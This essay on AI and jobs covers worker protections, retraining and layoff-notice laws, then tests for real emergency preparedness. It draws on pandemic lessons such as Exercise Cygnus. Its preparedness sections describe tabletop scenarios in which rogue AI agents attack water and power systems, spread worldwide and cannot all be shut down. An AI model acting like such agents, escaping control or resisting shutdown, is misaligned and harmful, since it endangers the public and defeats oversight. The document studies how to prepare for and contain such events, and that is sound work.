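A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former US commerce secretary, found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the 2005–2019 trend implies, a shortfall of about 4.5 per cent. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

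They also cautioned that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The 1.5 million figure assumes that the old trend would have continued, so it is not a count of jobs lost to AI. A comparison between industries is slightly better evidence. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average in industries where AI use is widespread, but it hardly changed across the broader economy. This comparison could also mislead, because technology companies both use a lot of AI and hired heavily during the pandemic.

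Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, put worldwide call-centre headcount 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Of the 70 quarters since 2009, only the latest eight had lower headcount than a year earlier. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or declined while other office work kept growing. A weak economy doesn't easily explain that difference, but other changes in the industry could.

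Some of the countries with most to lose report growth in outsourcing. The industry employed about 1.9 million people in the Philippines in 2025 and is still expanding there, according to the Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Mzekandaba's *GBS sector stands firm amid jobs crunch, AI wave* (2026) reports that South Africa's industry body counted 26,346 new jobs serving foreign clients in 2025/26. These totals include work other than answering calls. AI may also be moving some call work abroad rather than eliminating it. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when language is less of an obstacle.

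Employers' own explanations don't settle whether AI is causing job cuts. US employers blamed AI for 142,393 announced job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21 per cent of all cuts, up from 54,694 a year earlier, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas. Yet New York has asked employers since 2025 to disclose in official layoff notices whether AI was involved, and none has cited it, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). Employers may like to mention AI to investors, who may take it as a sign of efficiency, but prefer not to mention it to a labour department.

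### Notice and consultation

California's SB 951, signed on 30 September 2026, will require employers to say in their layoff notices when AI or automation wholly or substantially caused the cuts. It takes effect on 1 January according to KQED's *California Will Soon Require Employers to State It Plainly*, but in July 2027 according to Giella. The 60-day notice period and the penalties stay the same, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, so workers get more information but no more time. A companion law, SB 947, bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss anyone. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed both laws because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

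Laws like these apply when an employer dismisses people, so they don't cover most of the change that the Burning Glass report describes. A firm that leaves 20 posts empty as people resign doesn't have to notify anybody. Staff can ask for more than the law requires, such as a yearly figure for trainee and entry-level hiring, and six months' warning before the employer introduces a system that would replace jobs.

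Consultation also tends to start too late. An employer in Great Britain that plans at least 20 redundancies at one site within 90 days must start consulting at least 30 days before the first dismissal, or 45 days if there are 100 or more. By then the employer may already have bought the software. The 2025 agreement between the American healthcare company Kaiser Permanente and unions representing 62,000 of its workers involves workers much earlier. According to MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal*, they have a say at every stage, from choosing which problems AI should solve to designing the tools and training staff. A union copying the deal should also settle what happens when the two sides disagree, since having a say does not give workers a veto.

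A blunter clause in the 2026 contract for seven union members at a Washington, D.C., bookshop allows AI to enhance their work but not to replace or displace human labour, according to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause*. A bookshop gives up little by agreeing to this, but larger employers will resist. Public sector unions in Ontario have brought AI clauses into contract talks, but an arbitration ruling showed that employers were resisting, Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) reports. Still, a union can enforce its contract, unlike the voluntary promises that staff have won from AI companies.

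### Retraining, redeployment and severance

Retraining is the easiest of these measures for an employer to promise, but its record is mixed. A large US trial, which the research firm Mathematica reported in 2017, randomly varied whether jobseekers at public job centres could get funded training on top of other help. Access to the funding had not raised their earnings after 30 months. But Benjamin Hyman's 2018 study of Americans who lost jobs to foreign trade found that those who got into a support programme that included retraining earned about $50,000 more over ten years than similar workers who didn't, although the yearly advantage had disappeared by the end.

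The best results come from programmes that train people for particular jobs in a growing industry. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of these in 2022 and found earnings gains of 12 to 34 per cent. The programmes screened applicants and mostly served low-paid workers, so an office worker dismissed at 55 might gain less. None of these studies tested an employer retraining its own staff, but they still suggest asking for training that leads to a named vacancy, with a guaranteed interview or a trial period in the new job, rather than a general course in "AI skills".

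Moving people to other jobs within the same organisation spares them a job search that often ends badly. Revelio Labs found that in middle-income countries, only 10.8 per cent of call-centre workers who changed jobs moved into technical support, customer success or software and data roles, where median pay rose by 7 to 13 per cent. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. McKinsey's *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only about one in seven Americans who have to leave a declining occupation could move to a growing one with little or no retraining. Roughly 85 per cent of the growing jobs require a credential, so an employer that pays for a licence or certificate may help more than one that runs its own course.

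Severance pay helps even when nobody can predict which skills will be useful. But a few months' pay won't cover the whole loss. Research by Goldman Sachs, summarised by Whiteboard Advisors, found that workers displaced by new technology had lower earnings and less job security for the following decade. Public income support has to cover some of the rest.

### Which argument suits which audience

Managers respond best to their own figures, so someone proposing a plan can replace the invented numbers in the retailer example with the firm's real call volumes and refund limits. If the full plan looks too expensive, they can ask for the alarm and off switch first. Agreeing terms with a union may also make AI easier to introduce. At Kaiser Permanente, researchers found that front-line workers were more receptive to AI when union representatives they knew personally reassured them about it.

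Unions and managers share an interest in manual fallback, because it requires people who can still do the work. But the retailer needed only 16 such people, so unions will need the evidence on pay after displacement to argue for everyone else.

Jackson suggests that insurers' reactions to AI failures could push firms to manage the risk, but also recalls fears after the September 2001 attacks that insurers would stop covering terrorism. Something similar has begun with AI. Since January 2026, the company that drafts standard policy wording for US insurers has offered them clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. An employer should check its own policy for such a clause. Insurers want fewer and more predictable claims, so the employer can offer its insurer its permission list and the results of its switch-off drills in exchange for removing the clause.

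Investors can use the point in Jackson's paper that AI is worth only its benefits minus the cost of its failures. A firm that announces savings from AI agents should therefore be able to tell shareholders what a three-day outage would cost and how long it could operate without its main supplier.

Regulators already require many employers to keep essential services running, so a campaigner can ask them to enforce an existing duty instead of writing a new one. Since March 2025, for example, UK banks have had to be able to keep disruption to their important services within set limits in severe but plausible scenarios, and the failure of an AI agent is now one such scenario. Jackson warns that businesses may not pay for protection if a failure can still reach them through a careless supplier or customer. No single firm can solve this problem, but regulators can help with a rule that covers all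 of them.

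## How to tell whether preparedness is real

Ministries and employers can answer almost any request for preparedness with a document. The UK government had a pandemic strategy before Covid-19 but virtually abandoned it when the virus arrived, according to *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. A working capability means that specific people can do a specific job within a known time, and that somebody has watched them do it.

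### Eight tests

These tests run roughly from the cheapest to the most demanding, and they suit a bank or a retailer as well as a government:

1. One named person has the authority to start the plan and give orders under it, and has a deputy. A committee doesn't pass.
2. The money is in the current budget, under its own heading. An announced total doesn't pass.
3. Staff are in post. Vacancies don't count, and neither do people who would have another job to do in the same emergency.
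4. The emergency contacts answer an unannounced call at night or at a weekend.
5. The real decision-makers have been through a tabletop exercise on this kind of emergency.
6. Operators have done the work in a live exercise, such as cancelling an agent's access keys or running a water plant by hand.
7. The organisation has published what went wrong.
8. Somebody has fixed the faults and repeated the part of the exercise that failed.

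An organisation can pass a later test and still fail an earlier one, for example by holding an impressive exercise with staff borrowed for the day.

Contact chains fail more often than people expect. Suppose a warning has to pass through five people, each of whom answers 90 per cent of night-time calls. The chain works 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). If each person has an equally reliable deputy, the figure rises to about 95 per cent (0.99⁵), as long as the two don't miss calls for the same reason. Officials should test the chain themselves, because calls from campaigners tie up emergency lines. Campaigners can ask when the last test took place and how long it took to reach someone who could act.

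A player in a tabletop exercise can simply say "we switch it off", but in a live exercise an engineer has to work out how to do it. The engineer should work on an isolated copy of the network, since AISI's own hacking tests showed in August that a test can affect real people.

### Designing an AI tabletop exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that other organisations can copy. Ten to 16 people spend two hours discussing a crisis, without preparing beforehand. In the version reported, they played members of the US National Security Council's senior committee, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs the players, who recommend a response to the president. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and they decide again. Notetakers record what the players argue about and which abilities and plans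 they wish they had.

RAND designed this format to explore a problem. A government that wants to test its own plan should use the people who would hold those jobs in a real emergency, and give them the actual plan and contact list. For the water company scenario in the model request to the Cabinet Office, the players would be the minister, duty officials from the Cabinet Office, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AISI, the water company's control-room manager, and duty engineers from two AI developers and a cloud provider. Another person would play journalists and worried customers. The new information could arrive like this:

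| Time in the scenario | What the players learn | Decision to record |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 6 p.m. | The water company has lost control of several pumping stations. | Who leads, and whom do they call? |
| Friday, 9 p.m. | The attack looks like the work of a foreign state. Two AI developers are still checking their own tests. | What is worth doing whoever is responsible? |
| Saturday, 2 a.m. | An American developer admits that the agents are its own. It can stop most of them, but not all. | Who asks for a shutdown, and under what legal power? |
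| Saturday, 8 a.m. | A shutdown would also cut off a hospital group. A rumour says the tap water is poisoned. | Does it go ahead, and who tells the public what? |
| Monday, 10 a.m. | The water supply is back. The developer won't hand over its records. | Who investigates, and can they compel the developer? |

For each decision, a notetaker writes down who made it, when, and what information they lacked. If nobody decides before the next update, the notetaker records that too. The Friday evening clue is deliberately misleading. Hallett recommends that an outside "red team" challenge the design of pandemic exercises. An AI exercise needs the same challenge, because officials may unconsciously write a scenario that their plan can handle.

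### What recent AI exercises found

RAND ran its "Robot Insurgency" exercise four times, beginning in spring 2025. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and are spreading worldwide.

The players' response depended on whom they blamed. If China was behind the attack, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to prepare for conflict around Taiwan. If the cause was a rogue AI agent, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They couldn't easily do both, so they looked for actions that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. They didn't know which systems the government could shut down, or which to unplug first. Many said the United States had no detailed plan for such an attack. In the two runs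 that discussed public messaging, players disagreed about whether to encourage people to destroy dangerous machines themselves.

The July break-in supports the finding about blame, since even OpenAI was slow to discover that the agents were its own. Other findings are weaker. About two-thirds of the 50 players were analysts rather than current or former officials. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, but the scenario began with the agents already everywhere. The exercises also showed what officials would want but did not test whether any phone line or off switch worked.

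RAND has run hundreds of simulations of AI crises, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the proposals from one simulation, about AI and biological weapons, included better disease surveillance and closer monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread. Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted a full-day exercise in spring 2025. The resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios* from the Canadian think tank CIGI, urged governments to start assessing the most challenging scenarios immediately. In an older game, Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and companies racing to build advanced AI. The lessons in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) come from questioning the game's three senior facilitators, so they are informed opinions rather than measurements.

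*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately rehearsing the aftermath of a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. The planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress. OpenAI said its exercises covered a range of scenarios that it didn't treat as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. Anyone assessing a company's exercise should ask which decisions it covered, because practising what to tell Congress doesn't prepare engineers to stop an AI agent.

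### The countries that ranked first and second

The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, scored 195 countries on readiness for epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100, and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. Covid-19 then killed more than a million people in the United States, and by June 2023 the UK had recorded over 225,000 deaths involving the disease.

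Early studies suggested that the Global Health Security Index did not predict which countries would have fewer COVID-19 deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared countries' scores on the index with their deaths per million up to July 2020. The correlation was weak, at 0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1, and countries with higher scores tended to have slightly more deaths.

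Timing is part of the explanation. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared scores with deaths in major EU countries and the UK. Early in the pandemic, higher scores went with more deaths (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no relationship, and by July 2021 higher scores went with fewer deaths (−0.55). The virus may have reached the best-connected countries first, and some of them got vaccines earlier.

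Countries also differ in how well they count deaths. If two countries each lose 100 people per 100,000, but one records 90 of those deaths and the other 30, the country with better records will look three times worse. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrected for missing deaths and for age, since older populations were more vulnerable. Before the corrections, preparedness scores had no clear link to deaths 300 days after a country's first case. After them, a 10 per cent higher score went with about 10 per cent fewer deaths, although the true figure could be anywhere from zero to nearly 20 per cent.

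Studies with better data still disagree. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, studied 177 countries up to September 2021 and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and rates of infection or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. Their study measured different outcomes over a longer period than the others, which may explain some of the disagreement. None of these studies can show that preparedness caused the difference in deaths, because countries that score well differ from the rest in many other ways.

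The index probably measured something useful, but not how a particular government would perform. One reason may be that it gave little weight to exercising response plans. According to *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic*, exercises made up 13.7 per cent of one of its six categories, slightly less than having the plans. If the categories counted equally, exercises made up about 2 per cent of the total score. An index of AI preparedness could repeat this mistake by rewarding countries for publishing strategies.

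### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016, more than 950 people from British government departments, health services, prisons and local emergency groups spent three days rehearsing a flu pandemic. In the scenario, the disease had been spreading for seven weeks and would infect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The exercise, called Cygnus, produced 22 detailed lessons and the conclusion that the UK's plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic.

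Hallett's account of what followed the exercise is the best-documented evidence that holding one does not prove readiness. Ministers discussed further work in February 2017, but nobody at the meeting mentioned the exercise's main conclusion, and their committee never met again. Officials set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, which went a year without meeting. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, felt "reassured that essentially everything was in hand because there was a structure". In June 2020, months into the Covid-19 pandemic, work on 14 of the 22 lessons was still incomplete. Nobody had dealt with the need for more social care capacity, although it had come up repeatedly.

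One cause was that officials had moved staff to Operation Yellowhammer, the planning for leaving the European Union without a deal. Ministers told the inquiry that this work had also helped, because it left the government with about 15,000 extra staff to redeploy and a better understanding of supply chains. They may well be right, but the Cygnus corrections remained unfinished, and Hallett judged that the corrections would have missed their deadline anyway. She also blamed bureaucracy, lost institutional memory and a lack of openness. The Local Government Association saw the Cygnus report only after another organisation went to court in 2020.

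The exercise itself covered only flu, began too late in the outbreak to practise stopping the spread, and included just 8 of 42 local emergency groups. The UK would therefore have lacked a tested system of mass testing and contact tracing even if officials had completed all 22 corrections. Hallett concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic and that its emergency planning had failed its citizens.

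The inquiry recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, a published report within three months of any civil emergency exercise, and an action plan within six months, with exceptions for national security. The UK Government (2025) listed the inquiry's recommendation for regular published reports on preparedness as closed in June 2025. The government has also said it will track its response to the inquiry's second report on a dashboard. Outsiders still need to check what officials did before closing an item.

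### Where the comparison with AI fails

Pandemics are much better understood than AI emergencies. Planners can draw on more than a century of outbreaks, and researchers can compare deaths across nearly 200 countries. No similar record exists for AI, so nobody can yet check whether a country with a high AI preparedness score would suffer less harm.

An AI emergency could also develop in hours. In early 2020, British officials had several weeks to write new policy and could move thousands of staff into new jobs. For AI, the contact test therefore matters more and the ability to recruit quickly matters less. Unlike a virus, an AI system may also have an owner who can switch it off. Publishing a list of weaknesses is riskier for AI, because attackers, and perhaps AI agents themselves, could read it. A government can reduce this risk by publishing the number of faults and the deadlines for fixing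 them while keeping the technical details secret.

After Cygnus, officials identified problems, moved on to something more urgent and counted having a board as progress. This failure had little to do with viruses, so officials could repeat it after an AI exercise.

### How readiness decays

Even a team that passes every test will get worse as its staff leave. If a quarter leave each year, only 42 per cent of those who took part in an exercise will still be there three years later (0.75³). Handover notes help, but a new duty officer also needs to practise. One-off grants cause a similar problem because they can pay for an exercise but leave no money for repairs the following year.

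AI plans also go out of date faster than flu plans. At the doubling rate AISI found, models can handle hacking tasks about five times as long after a year, so a year-old exercise may have prepared people for much weaker attacks. Organisations should repeat the relevant parts every year and whenever a new model crosses a capability threshold.

Decay in preparedness is hard to see when departments count announcements as completed work. The original deadline for finishing all the work on pandemic flu was early 2018. In April 2018, two ministers wrote that "a lot has been achieved" and promised the next update for early 2019. A simple remedy is to give every pass an expiry date, perhaps three months for a contact test and a year for an exercise.

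### Scoring Britain's work on AI agents

This is how the work on AI-agent incidents that the Cabinet Office announced on 12 October 2026 scored on public evidence in early December:

| Test | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Named person | Lord Vallance chairs the taskforce that runs the wider programme, but the announcement names nobody to lead this work. | Unknown |
| Money | The October spending package includes £120m for AISI, with no stated share for this work. | Unknown |
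| Staff in post | NCSC and AISI employ relevant experts. The number assigned to this work is not public. | Partly met |
| Contact test | The announcement mentions none. | Unknown |
| Tabletop exercise | The announcement mentions none. | Unknown |
| Live exercise | The announcement mentions none. | Unknown |
| Published findings | The announcement gives no date for any. | Unknown |
| Completed corrections | These depend on an exercise or a real incident revealing faults. | Unknown |

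The programme partly meets one of the eight tests, and its results on the other seven are unknown. This doesn't mean that it has failed, because the work was less than eight weeks old, officials may have done more than they have announced, and some details should stay secret.

A real attack has since added some urgency. Prime Minister Andy Burnham confirmed that a cyberattack, probably using AI tools, had hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and he proposed a rapid review of every department's cyber defences (Khan, 2026, *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*). If the review reports who took charge and how quickly, it could supply some of the missing evidence, although an attack by people using AI differs from agents acting by themselves. Other statements that week don't affect the score. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reported that the AI minister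 had advised people to open a second bank account, and that Burnham would push for major safeguards before the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027.

Waiting for the summit would use up a good part of the available time. NCSC's *Cyber chief*, published in November, warned that the UK faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. By April 2027, six months after the announcement, the programme could reasonably have passed the first four tests. A supportive MP could now ask the Cabinet Office four questions whose answers would be of little help to an attacker: who leads the work, what its budget is for 2027–28, how many of its posts are filled, and when officials last tested their contacts outside office hours.
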